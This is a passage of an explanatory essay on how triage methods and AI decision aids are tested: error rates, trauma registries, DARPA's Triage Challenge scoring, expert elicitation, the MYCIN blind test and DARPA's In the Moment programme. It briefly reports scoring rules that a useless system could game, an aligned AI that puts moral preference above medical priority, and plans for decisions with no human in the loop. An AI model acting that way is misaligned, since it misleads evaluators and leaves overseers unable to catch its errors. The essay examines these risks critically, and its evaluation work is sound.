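Suppose a bomb injures 100 people, of whom 20 are critical. A triage method flags 30 people as critical, and 15 of them are.

| | Critical | Not critical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of critical casualties that the method flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. *Under-triage* is the share it misses, here 25%. *Specificity* is the share of non-critical casualties that it leaves unflagged, here 65 of 80, or 81%. *Over-triage* is the share of flagged casualties who are not critical, here 15 of 30, or 50%.

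Some researchers define over-triage as the share of all casualties who get too urgent a tag, which would be 15% here. A method with 13% over-triage in one study may therefore be no better than a method with 50% in another.

Over-triage and under-triage can both cause deaths. According to *Accuracy and Timeliness of Prehospital Global Triage System Protocols in Mass Disasters*, too much over-triage overwhelms hospitals, while under-triage delays care for the people who need it most.

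Over-triage also depends on how common major trauma is. *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)* examined ambulance patients in four English trauma networks and found that only 3.1% had major trauma. Among 1,000 such patients, the method in the table would catch 23 of the 31 major trauma cases but also flag 182 other people. Over-triage would rise from 50% to 89% with the same sensitivity and specificity.

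### A train crash

Kahn and colleagues compared the START tags given to victims of a train crash in California with how badly hurt they turned out to be, using criteria fixed in advance. *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel* lists 265 victims in the study, but *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* lists 148.

The researchers had hoped for at least 90% sensitivity and specificity in each category, but no category achieved both. START gave many people too urgent a tag. It correctly tagged every victim who belonged in the red category, but the 95% confidence interval for this 100% sensitivity ran from 16% to 100%, the interval that two successes in two cases produce. Even a crash that injures more than a hundred people can include too few critical patients to measure the most serious error, failing to tag them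 red.

By contrast, in a study of 100 patients hurt in everyday incidents, START correctly identified only 13.8% of those who belonged in the red category, according to *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents*.

### Comparing rules on hospital records

Trauma registries, which are databases of injured patients, contain enough cases to compare triage rules. Researchers can apply ten rules to the same patients on a computer and see which performs best. They often summarise each rule's performance as an AUC (area under the curve). When the outcome is death, this is the chance that the rule ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as more urgent than a randomly chosen patient who survived, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

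*Management of mass casualty incidents*, a clinical guideline, tabulates two large studies that tested triage rules against patient records. Malik and colleagues applied ten rules to 195,709 patients. For those aged 16 to 64, the guideline lists an AUC for predicting death of 0.80 for START and only 0.46 for the Modified Physiological Triage Tool (MPTT). Cross and colleagues applied START to 530,695 patients and got an AUC of 0.846. Moving patients over 75 from green to yellow raised it to 0.858, so a very simple change could reduce a weakness found in the registry data. The guideline notes that neither study took place in a mass-casualty setting.

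An AUC of 0.46 seems odd for a rule that Vassallo, Smith and Wallis (2017), in *Major incident triage and the implementation of a new triage tool*, described as the most sensitive available for predicting who needs a lifesaving procedure. This may be partly because the two studies tested the rule against different outcomes, death and the need for treatment. But a bad rule can also have high sensitivity, since tagging everybody red gives a sensitivity of 100%.

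*Paediatric major incident triage* judged triage methods by how well they identified children under 16 who needed urgent major surgery or resuscitation. The table applies the study's error rates to a hypothetical disaster with 100 injured children, 20 of them critical.

| Rule | Critical children flagged (of 20) | Other children flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| BCD Triage Sieve (UK military) | 15 | 46 |
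| MPTT | 12 | 52 |
| CareFlight | 8 | 4 |
| JumpSTART (START adapted for children) | 7 | 5 |

The MPTT flagged 59% of the critical children and 65% of the others, which is worse than choosing at random.

The study concluded that the military rule performed best because it missed the fewest critical children. That is sensible if ambulances and surgeons can handle all 61 children the rule marked as urgent. If they can take only twelve, CareFlight would fill the places with eight critical children and four others, while twelve picked at random from the military rule's 61 would include about three critical children. The registry can supply these numbers, but somebody still has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one critical child. DARPA's In the Moment programme, which deals with decisions that have no agreed right answer, takes its standard from trusted experts.

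### Exercises with simulated casualties

Exercise organisers decide beforehand how badly hurt each casualty is meant to be. *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time* examined 1,090 simulated casualties from full-scale exercises. Responders using START tagged 83.6% of all casualties correctly, over-triaged 12.6% and under-triaged 3.7%.

An exercise is a good test of whether people can apply the START triage rule under some pressure, but it can't show whether the rule sorts casualties well. If the rule overlooks internal bleeding, a responder who follows it exactly can get full marks in the exercise and still leave a real patient to die.

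*The Ten Second Triage Tool* compared a new British rule with an older one, MITT, using 37 simulated casualties in each run. With the new rule, 80.3% of tags were correct, compared with 79.3% with the old one. Practice seems to have mattered more than the rule. One ambulance group scored 73.0% with the old rule in the first run and 81.1% with it in the seventh. A developer who tests medics without an AI aid in the morning and with it in the afternoon could mistake improvement from practice for a benefit of the aid.

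### Why everyday patients are a doubtful substitute

The typical patient in the *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)* was an elderly woman who had fallen. A bomb in a station injures people of all ages, often through a combination of fragments, burns and pressure waves. The study found that triage tools had higher sensitivity but lower specificity for patients aged 16 to 65, for penetrating wounds and for high-energy injuries. Results from everyday patients may therefore underestimate how well a rule catches critical bombing victims and overestimate how well it avoids false alarms.

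Injuries in military records are closer to those from a bombing than injuries in civilian records are. Vassallo and colleagues used a registry of war casualties from 2006 to 2013 alongside a civilian one. However, soldiers are mostly young and fit, and many wear body armour, so their injuries and outcomes may differ from those of civilians.

For a chemical release, the registries are little help in predicting even the direction of the error. A nerve agent can stop someone's breathing without leaving a wound. People who inhale phosgene, an industrial gas used as a weapon in the First World War, can feel fairly well for hours before their lungs fill with fluid. START would give them a green tag because they can walk, and an AI model trained on car crashes might do the same.

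The setting also differs. An ambulance crew with one patient has time to attach sensors and measure blood pressure, while a medic with forty may have only a few seconds for each. An aid that needs a complete set of vital signs might never receive one from the medic.

### When triage changes the outcome

Survival can be a misleading measure of whether a triage decision was right, even though hospitals record it reliably. It depends on treatment, and triage helped to decide who got treatment. Suppose an aid flags ten people with internal bleeding and surgeons save nine of them. If researchers count a flag as correct only if the patient died, the aid has one success and nine false alarms, so it appears less accurate when surgeons save more of the patients it flags.

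To check a triage method, many researchers ask whether a patient needed a lifesaving procedure, such as surgery to stop bleeding, but they usually count the patients who received one. This works fairly well on an ordinary day, when nearly everyone who needs an operation gets it. After a bombing, a woman who needed surgery but never reached a surgeon may enter the records as someone who did not need it. An AI model trained on those records would learn to give people like her a low priority. Ordinary trauma patients have the wrong injuries for testing disaster triage, but rationing of care distorts their records much less.

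### Scores for rationing intensive care

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many American states planned to ration ventilators by patients' scores if there were too few. Most plans relied on SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points according to how badly it is failing. Doctors had developed SOFA in the 1990s to describe organ failure in patients with severe infections. Nobody could have validated it for COVID-19 beforehand, because the disease was new.

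A 2021 study in JAMA by Raschke and colleagues checked the SOFA score retrospectively, comparing the scores of 675 COVID-19 patients before they went on ventilators with which of them died. The scores predicted death with an AUC of 0.59, only slightly better than guessing, while age alone had an AUC of 0.66.

Ashana and colleagues (2021) examined the records of about 113,000 patients from 27 hospitals and found that SOFA overestimated the risk of death for Black patients. If hospitals had used it to ration care, they would have wrongly excluded 9.4% of Black patients from the highest priority group. Removing creatinine, a substance in the blood that SOFA uses to assess kidney function, reduced the disparity. An overall accuracy figure would not have revealed this, so testers need to calculate error rates separately for each group that a disaster might affect.

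Even a score that predicted death perfectly might be unsuitable for rationing ventilators. Suppose one patient has a 90% chance of survival with a ventilator and 80% without, and another has 50% with one and 0% without. A score based on the risk of death on a ventilator favours the first patient, but a ventilator would raise the second patient's chance of survival five times as much. Raschke's patients had all received ventilators, so their records don't show how they would have done without one.

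### What AI tests count as correct

Recent studies of language models for triage mostly concern ordinary emergency patients. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tested seven models on the records of 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital. It scored each answer against the urgency level that one of 25 emergency physicians had chosen at the time. DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best, matching the physician in 61.7% of cases. All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

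Scoring a model against physicians' diagnoses measures how often it agrees with them. The model would lose a mark for spotting a heart attack that the physician had missed, and gain one for repeating the physician's mistake.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer models on patients' questions about breathing problems and compared their answers with urgency levels that researchers had set beforehand. ChatGPT-5.5 matched the level exactly in 77.3% of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70.7% and Grok 4.1 in 63.3%. On high-risk questions, the models under-triaged 8%, 16% and 22% of cases respectively. These high-risk figures are more useful to a medic than the averages, but answering a typed question about a cough is very different from assessing a casualty in a smoke-filled station.

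Systems that use cameras and sensors face a shortage of realistic data. *ATRACT* (2026) describes a triage aid that combines drone video with readings from body-worn sensors. Its developers had no realistic heart and breathing data from injured people, so they altered their recordings to imitate injury. The system then recognised people's actions with 85.7% accuracy. Actions are a clue to how badly someone is hurt, but this test did not check whether the system could assign the right triage category.

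Researchers can also improve a result by leaving out a failure. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) describes robots that entered three staged disasters: a battlefield, a convoy ambush and an aeroplane crash. It reports results only for the first two, where the system "achieved stable deployment". The paper discloses this choice, which is reasonable for studying how the software combines its evidence. But a buyer wants to know how often the whole system works, and the aeroplane scenario counts as a failure in that measure.

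Samples are also small. The field tests in *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026) used scenes with 20 simulated casualties. Even if a system assessed all 20 correctly, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would be about 14%. That calculation assumes independent trials, but casualties in the same smoke and light are not independent.

### The DARPA Triage Challenge

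DARPA ran the largest recent test of AI triage, a three-year prize competition that ended in November 2026. The data competition tested algorithms on data from real patients who had not been in a disaster, while the systems competition had robots and drones search a realistic staged disaster scene where nobody was hurt.

HSToday's *Teams Developing Datasets to Support DARPA Triage Challenge* describes the challenge's data as trauma patients' vital signs and treatments, recorded from the first care in the field to the trauma centre. The algorithms had to predict who would need lifesaving interventions. In the 2025 round, the leading team, MSAI, scored 25.87 with extensive health records and 25.53 with only vital signs, according to DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events*. The similar scores are encouraging for disaster use, because a medic at a bombed station won't have anyone's medical history.

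In the systems competition, actors and mannequins played the casualties. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) set out several tests of single skills, such as finding people and measuring their pulse from a distance. The search test rewards speed and penalises false reports:

score = 100 × Σ(*L* − 0.5*K*) / (*C* × *T*).

*C* is the number of casualties and *T* the number of five-second intervals in the run. For each interval, *L* is the number of casualties found so far and *K* the number of false reports so far. A team that finds all 20 casualties exactly halfway through gets 50 points. If it also sends four false reports at that moment, it gets 45. In the formula, a false report counts half as much as a missed casualty. This weighting is a value judgement, and a rescue service with few medics might choose a harsher penalty for false reports.

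Scoring rules can also reward a useless system. According to DARPA's *Systems Competition*, a team in the 2025 event earned 4 points for correctly reporting whether a casualty was bleeding severely and lost 2 for a wrong report. If one casualty in five were bleeding severely, a system that always reported no severe bleeding would average 2.8 points out of 4 on this item while missing every severe bleed.

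The final of the DARPA Triage Challenge simulated a street market just after a tornado, with 54 casualties. Violante (2026), in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, describes people trapped in basements, slumped in cars and wandering around asking for help. RoboScout, a University of Maryland team with drones and three robot dogs, won the $1.5 million grand prize.

Medics worked with the machines in this round. Each casualty with a life-threatening injury had a preset time of death, and the organisers counted the casualty as treated if a medic arrived early enough. The organisers therefore knew what would happen to every casualty with and without treatment, which no hospital record can show. But they had made up these outcomes, and if real people bleed to death faster than the preset times, a slow system will look better than it is.

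Other right answers had similar limits. Any living casualty who did not respond was in the top evacuation category by definition, so the machines were partly learning to apply a simple rule. For the pulse test, the right answer was the actor's measured heart rate. This was real ground truth, but it was a healthy person's heart rate even when the actor was playing someone bleeding to death.

DARPA describes the grand prize as an award for "most lives saved", but under its rules treated casualties made up only 20% of the score. Finding and classifying casualties quickly made up 50%, and evacuation decisions made up 30%. A team could earn another 15 points if its machines ran autonomously at least 60% of the time. The formula does not compare the result with what the same medics would have achieved without robots.

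The rankings also depended heavily on the task. DART, the runner-up, had won three of the four single-skill prizes, and RoboScout only the one for vital signs. This supports the earlier point that good components do not guarantee a good system. RoboScout's win is weak evidence that its system is better, because each team had only one run in the championship. In the first event, in 2024, six of the eleven teams scored zero on at least two of the three courses. One of those six had the highest score on the remaining course, so a buyer who had seen only that course would have badly misjudged its system.

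To win a single-skill prize, a team had to meet a minimum standard, such as 60% accuracy in the rapid triage test. Human responders with a printed card were 83.6% accurate in the START exercises, but the tasks were too different for a fair comparison. The robots had to work from a distance, sometimes in smoke or darkness. The rules excluded hazardous materials, so the competition did not test how the systems would perform in a chemical release.

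## Expert judgement as the standard

Testers without ground truth often use expert judgement instead, as in the Greek hospital study, and for a military or nuclear crisis they may have nothing else. Experts can supply probabilities that an aid needs as inputs, grade its output, or set the example it should imitate. Each use supports a different conclusion about the aid.

### Testing the experts first

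Bayes' rule requires a prior probability of attack, which no database contains, so somebody has to estimate it. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining and combining experts' judgements, often as probabilities. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the first attempt to standardise the practice and found that its experts differed widely.

In 1988 the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed testing the experts and weighting them by their results. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, explain this method, which Cooke calls the classical model. The experts answer target questions, whose answers nobody knows, and calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives low, middle and high estimates, and should be 90% sure that the true value lies between the low and the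 high.

Over ten calibration questions, the truth should fall outside a good expert's range about once. A good expert would have three or more misses 7% of the time, four or more about 1% of the time, and five or more 0.2% of the time. In simplified form, an expert's calibration score is the probability that a good expert would have at least as many misses. (The full version also counts how often the truth falls above and below the middle estimate.) An expert could avoid misses by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so a second score, for informativeness, is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores.

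Here is an invented example with two experts:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses in ten questions | 1 | 4 |
| Calibration score | 0.65 | 0.013 |
| Informativeness score | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 0.65 | 0.026 |
| Weight | 96% | 4% |

Suppose the target question is how many hours a country would need to disperse its mobile missiles. Expert A thinks there is a 20% chance that it would take less than a day, and Expert B thinks there is a 60% chance. A plain average gives 40%, while the weighted average gives 22%. B's narrower ranges did not add much to B's weight. This is typical because, within a study, informativeness usually varies between experts by a factor of about three, while calibration varies by several orders of magnitude. The method also gives no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff.

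Many experts do badly on these tests. Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, with about 320 established experts. Only 87 had a calibration score above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. In research they review, experts' ratings of one another matched years of experience and publication records but not performance. In one study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, seven of the nine specialists received no weight. The other two, combined, had a calibration score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 for a simple average of all nine.

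That last comparison favours performance weighting, because it used the same questions to set the weights and to score the result. For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights with 80% of the calibration questions and scored the result on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weighting did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about once in five million tries.

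The advantage came from narrower ranges, since performance weighting had a somewhat lower calibration score than equal weighting on the held-back questions (0.43 against 0.54). Other researchers found weaker results. Clemen, who first raised the problem, found that performance weighting won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in one analysis but not in a larger one. They had removed one question at a time, which Colson and Cooke argue is unfair to performance weighting. If an expert did badly on a question, removing it raises that expert's weight just before the method predicts the answer to that question. The objection is sound, though Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both favourable studies. All these tests use calibration questions, because the answers to the target questions rarely become known.

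Suitable calibration questions are hard to find for a nuclear crisis. General knowledge questions won't do, because experts are no better than other people at estimating, say, the population of Venice, and their answers don't predict how well they will do in their own field. Analysts could instead ask how many false detections a satellite made last year, or how long a missile brigade took to leave its base in a recent exercise. Newly declassified files might also supply questions about old crises whose answers the experts have not seen. Experts who do well on such questions have shown that they know the equipment and procedures. But nobody has a stock of similar cases with known answers for testing whether they can predict if a frightened leader would order a launch. Colson and Cooke cite the view that where an outcome depends heavily on behaviour, expertise in predicting it may not exist.

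Scientists used the classical model throughout the eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, so danger and rarity alone don't rule it out. But that eruption lasted more than twenty years, so the experts could make forecasts about the same volcano and see what it did next.

An aid for a nuclear crisis could therefore use tested experts for inputs such as dispersal times. It would have to use untested experts for the probability of war, and it should at least show how far they disagree. Cooke and colleagues give an example in which one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives a range of 5 to 6, which neither expert believes. Similarly, an officer who sees "probability of attack: 5%" can't tell whether all the experts said 5% or half said almost zero and half said 10%.

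### A blind test of MYCIN

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections by applying rules drawn from specialists' experience. In two early studies, specialists approved of about 75% of its advice. They knew they were judging a computer, and one objected that it lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is". The developers recall in *The Problem of Evaluation* that they had wanted 90% approval. But they did not know how a human specialist would have scored, so they could not tell whether 75% was bad.

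*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) fixed both problems. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases. Five Stanford faculty specialists, three less senior people and MYCIN each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then graded all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that any came from a program.

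| Prescriber | Grades of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable infection (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (average 55.5%) | 0 for three of them, 1 for two |
| Fellow in infectious diseases | 48 (60%) | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but by only two grades over the best faculty member and on only ten cases. The result supports saying that MYCIN prescribed about as well as the specialists, but not that it prescribed better. The student's low score also shows that the graders could tell good prescribing from bad.

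Two graders judging the same prescription still disagreed about four times in ten on whether it was acceptable. Occasionally a grader gave different marks to identical treatments for the same patient. A later analysis treated the graders' own prescriptions as entries for their colleagues to judge. The graders averaged 70% approval, and half of them scored higher than all ten of the original prescribers, including MYCIN. So 65% was close to what a leading specialist could expect, and the developers' target of 90% had been unrealistic.

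The developers counted MYCIN as correct if it agreed with the experts, even when both turned out to be wrong about the infection. They had good reason to, because doctors often have to treat meningitis before the laboratory identifies the cause, and a sensible prescription can miss a rare bacterium that nobody would have suspected. A warning officer can also make a reasonable judgement that turns out to be wrong. But the laboratory did eventually identify the cause, so Yu and colleagues could check the experts' grades against it, as shown in the last column of the table, whereas experts' grades of advice on whether to blockade or bomb can't be checked against a known answer.

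Doctors never used MYCIN routinely, despite its good marks. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, also by the developers, gives the reasons. Most physicians were satisfied with the way they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in answers, many of them laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. This could take half an hour to an hour when the machine was busy. Other reasons were unrelated to the users: two of the team's medical experts were leaving, money was hard to find, and the researchers wanted to work on new problems. They stopped developing MYCIN in late 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made its knowledge out of date.

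The blind test could not have predicted any of this, because the researchers ran the program on prepared summaries and nobody was in a hurry. For their next system, which advised on chemotherapy, the developers began by studying how the clinic worked. The system replaced a paper form that doctors already had to fill in, and using it took five to seven minutes. A Stanford clinic began using it in 1981.

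Testers could adapt the MYCIN design to military advice by mixing an aid's recommendations with those of strong and weak staff officers and asking outside commanders to grade them all blind. That would show whether the advice meets a professional standard. The testers would need a separate test to find out whether an officer with four minutes could get the advice, understand it and notice when it was wrong.

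### Advice that looks right

Military organisations more often use face validation, which means asking knowledgeable people whether a system's behaviour looks right. A US Army pamphlet quoted by The Dupuy Institute calls it "a point of departure" for more thorough checks and warns that it is subject to the experts' biases. Lawrence, the institute's director, writes that these checks very rarely follow, and suspects that the process is often meant only to "sprinkle holy water" on a model. MYCIN's graders worked blind and compared the program with physicians of known skill. Face validation doesn't require blind grading or a comparison with skilled practitioners, so a developer can satisfy it by showing the system to a few senior officers who like what they see.

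Language models are good at producing text that looks right. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues collected 240 answers to prompts about decisions such as whether an approaching object is a ship, or whether to engage an enemy vessel or retreat. People rated the answers on scales from 1 to 5. Average scores were between 3.4 and 4.2 for plausibility and for giving clear actions, but only 2.43 for showing the assumptions, sources or reasoning behind the advice. An officer reading such answers could tell what they recommended but would have little basis for checking the advice.

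The raters judged how the answers came across and did not look for factual errors, so the study doesn't show how many answers were wrong. The raters also agreed poorly with one another. Their agreement on the six scales ranged from 0.04 to 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A developer who gets a favourable opinion of an aid from one expert might well have got a different opinion from another.

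A game in November 2025 showed what experts can and cannot detect in this way. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes how fifteen defence attachés (officers posted to embassies) and other senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries faced an ordinary version of ChatGPT 4.0 playing Russia. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard with a naval escort. The AI's instructions weighted Russian goals and institutions and penalised escalation. Afterwards, the players and four outside specialists on Russia assessed how realistic it had been.

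The specialists recognised much of the AI's behaviour. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI blocked the way with armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN, stopped exports of Arctic crude oil and staged film of the incident. However, the specialists found it too calm. It never made a nuclear threat or played what one of them described as Russia's repeated game of chicken. Wolfe thinks this was partly due to the penalty for escalation and partly because such models tend towards consensus.

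The experts also caught plain mistakes. The AI justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" by citing a 1974 convention on safety at sea, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention does not provide for such zones. The AI also offered Poland favourable terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland. A gamemaster had been checking the AI's moves for obvious errors and let both through. ChatGPT 4.0 is now several generations old, so these mistakes are weak evidence about current models, but they show the value of having people with varied knowledge review an aid's output.

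The complaint that the AI was too calm is harder to evaluate. The specialists were judging it against their own picture of Russia, and nobody can check what Russia would have done. The American analysts who dismissed Soviet fears of war in 1984 might have called a simulated Kremlin with those fears unrealistic, and they may well have been wrong. A system can pass face validation because it reproduces the experts' mistake. Wolfe accepts that validating the accuracy of such behaviour is "inherently difficult".

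### In the Moment

When DARPA announced its In the Moment programme in March 2022, it proposed to measure whether an AI decides as a trusted person would. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) takes the idea from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where a tumour's edge lies, so researchers check whether a computer's outline falls within the spread of outlines that experts draw. DARPA wanted to apply the same test to battlefield triage decisions on which experienced medics disagree.

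Researchers first had to describe how medics differ. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), a study of medical triage, presents scenarios in which each possible choice reflects a high or low level of an attribute such as risk aversion or fairness. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and the person who tried to stop the thief are both hurt, and the thief's injuries are worse. The unadjusted AI treats the thief first. When the researchers set it to a high level of "moral desert", it treats the other person first because that person has more "moral merit".

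The programme's later experiments used four attributes, defined by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*:

- **Merit focus:** how far someone gives priority according to patients' moral responsibility for the situation.
- **Affiliation focus:** how far someone favours patients with closer ties to their own military unit.
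- **Personal safety:** how far someone puts their own safety first when there may be danger.
- **Search or stay:** how far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones already found.

In *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, Kitware, one of the companies that built the AI, explains how the system imitates a person. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and the system then uses simple arithmetic to pick the option whose rating is closest to the person's own level. Suppose a medic's merit focus is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If treating the attacker first rates 0.1 and treating the victim first rates 0.9, the distances are 0.7 and 0.1, so the system chooses to treat the victim first.

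McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and report results for 64. The participants first made choices in written scenarios that measured their attributes. The researchers then showed them decisions from AI versions that were close to their own attributes (aligned), far from them (misaligned) or not adjusted (baseline). For each pairing of participant and AI version, they calculated an alignment score by comparing the participant's choices in the assessment with the AI's decisions. The participants rated how much they trusted each decision-maker and had to choose whether to delegate to the aligned version or the baseline.

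Alignment predicted trust only modestly, with a correlation of 0.22 when the AI matched one attribute and 0.23 when it matched several. At 0.22, alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings (0.22² ≈ 0.05). Yet the participants chose the aligned version over the baseline in 85% of the forced choices, where indifference would give 50%. Kitware says the goal for the programme's second phase was 85%.

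The two results are compatible. Some people rate every system highly and others trust none, which weakens the correlation across the whole group. But a sceptic who rates the aligned version 2.1 and the baseline 2.0 will still choose the aligned one every time. The 85% shows that participants consistently preferred one version, but not how strongly they preferred it or whether they would have handed over a real patient.

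A forced choice also leaves out options people may prefer. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants could delegate fully, check the AI's work or reject its help. Over 392 trials, they delegated fully in 12% and checked the work in 59%. Even when they had rated the system highly, they kept control in 79% of trials. The system and tasks were different, but these figures are a reason not to assume that the 85% who chose the aligned AI would delegate to it.

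McVay and colleagues also put people into a less restricted disaster scene in virtual reality. The attributes measured in the written scenarios predicted what people did there, including the order in which they treated casualties and how they reacted to a threat. This is useful evidence of external validity, but McVay and colleagues do not report effect sizes, and virtual reality lacks real danger.

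Britain ran its own trial with the programme's equipment and methods in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a March 2026 account by Dstl, the UK defence ministry's research laboratory, lists merit focus, affiliation, and a patient's expected quality and length of life among the factors studied. The trial measured the medics' priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. The medics then saw decisions presented as those of a "medic" but made by an AI that was either aligned or misaligned with them, and said whether they would delegate to that "medic". Dstl's account gives no results.

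The participants learned only after the exercise that the medic was an AI. As with MYCIN, this kept prejudice against computers from affecting their answers. However, the trial therefore measured trust in someone they believed was a human colleague. Medics in service would know they were dealing with a machine, and might trust the same decisions less or more.

### What willingness to delegate measures

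In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024), who managed the programme, defines the kind of trust relevant to it as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions, and contrasts this with AI researchers' usual focus on technical measures such as error rates. Willingness matters because, as MYCIN's developers found, good advice cannot help patients if doctors will not ask for it. But a medic can be equally willing to delegate to systems that differ greatly in how many lives they save.

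Alignment with expert judgement could make bad advice more attractive. If a medic tends to stay too long with the first casualty, an AI with the same habit will seem sensible to the medic, and it will leave other people undiscovered. A little evidence from other work suggests that people can trust AI more without producing better work with it. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) measured people's trust in delegating to AI before they did a task with it. Those who trusted it more had a better experience, but trust did not predict how complete or valid the finished work was.

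The programme replies that some choices have several right answers. If two soldiers are equally badly hurt and there is only one surgeon, treating either one first is not a medical error, so hospital data cannot provide an error rate for the choice. An AI still has to choose one of them, and it is reasonable to want it to choose as the responsible medic would have, instead of following a preference that nobody selected or knows about. McVay and colleagues describe their goal as "AI beyond competence", which implies that a system has to be competent as well as aligned.

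This is a good answer for choices that are matters of value, but only some of the four attributes are. Whether to search or stay is partly a question of fact. If an exercise uses preset times of death, as the DARPA Triage Challenge final did, its organisers could work out which policy would save more people. Medics may disagree because none of them has seen enough disasters to know, and a test that treats all their views as right answers would not help them find out.

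Some answers may also be wrong even if many experts would give them. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded soldier before another, which leaves little room for favouring one's own unit or punishing an attacker. In the *ALIGN* example, the thief had the worse injuries, so the aligned AI gave up medical priority to match a moral preference. The software did what its designers wanted, but a hospital or an army might still forbid that choice.

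The comparison with radiologists has a similar weakness, because a whole group of experts can be wrong in the same direction. An aid whose estimate fell in the middle of the published casualty forecasts for the 1991 Gulf War would have passed this test, even though its estimate would have been several times too high.

Testers could address much of this by checking competence first. They would score an aid's factual judgements, such as who is bleeding internally, against known answers, and rule out medically or legally unacceptable options. They would then use alignment only to choose among the remaining options. Testers could also include some aligned versions built to make medical mistakes. If medics delegated to those as readily as to the others, the 85% would be a reason to worry about the aid's influence on its users.

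This matters more as the human's role shrinks. Turek expected the programme to support both fully automated decisions and ones that a person can override, according to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023). Kitware says the second phase, which began in April 2025 and extends the work to cyber security, aims to delegate decisions with no human in the loop. Such a system is no longer a decision aid, because nobody is left to notice when it and the medic are both wrong.

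## Wargames, simulators and experiments with human users

When a person makes the final decision, testers have to measure how the person and the aid perform together. A good aid can still lead to poor decisions if the person relies on its advice more (*automation bias*) or less (*algorithm aversion*) than its accuracy warrants.

Suppose an aid answers yes-or-no questions and gets a share *e* of them wrong. Its user catches a share *c* of those errors, but also overrules a share *r* of the right answers. Together they are wrong on a share

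*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*r*

of the questions. Say the aid is wrong 10% of the time, and the user catches 60% of its errors and overrules 10% of its right answers. Out of 100 questions, four errors get past the user, who also turns nine right answers into wrong ones. The pair makes 13 mistakes, when the aid alone would have made ten.

Now suppose the developer halves the aid's error rate to 5%. Users rarely see a mistake any more, so they check less and catch only 20% of the errors. In four cases out of 100, an error still gets past them. This kind of complacency is well documented. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people accepted more bad advice from automation that was always highly accurate than from automation whose accuracy varied. Testers therefore can't combine *c* and *r* from an exercise with last year's version with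 this year's error rate.

### Turning a wargame into an experiment

A wargame is a structured simulation of conflict in which players make decisions and face their consequences. Proud Prophet, an American wargame of 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. According to *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025), the game shocked the players and helped to turn US policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled. A single game can show that an outcome is possible, but not what caused it. If the players had used an AI aid, the game could not have shown whether they would have avoided nuclear war without the aid.

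Rautenbach wants governments to fund experimental wargames, which have simpler rules, so that many groups can play, and which vary one thing at a time. A test of a decision aid could work like this:

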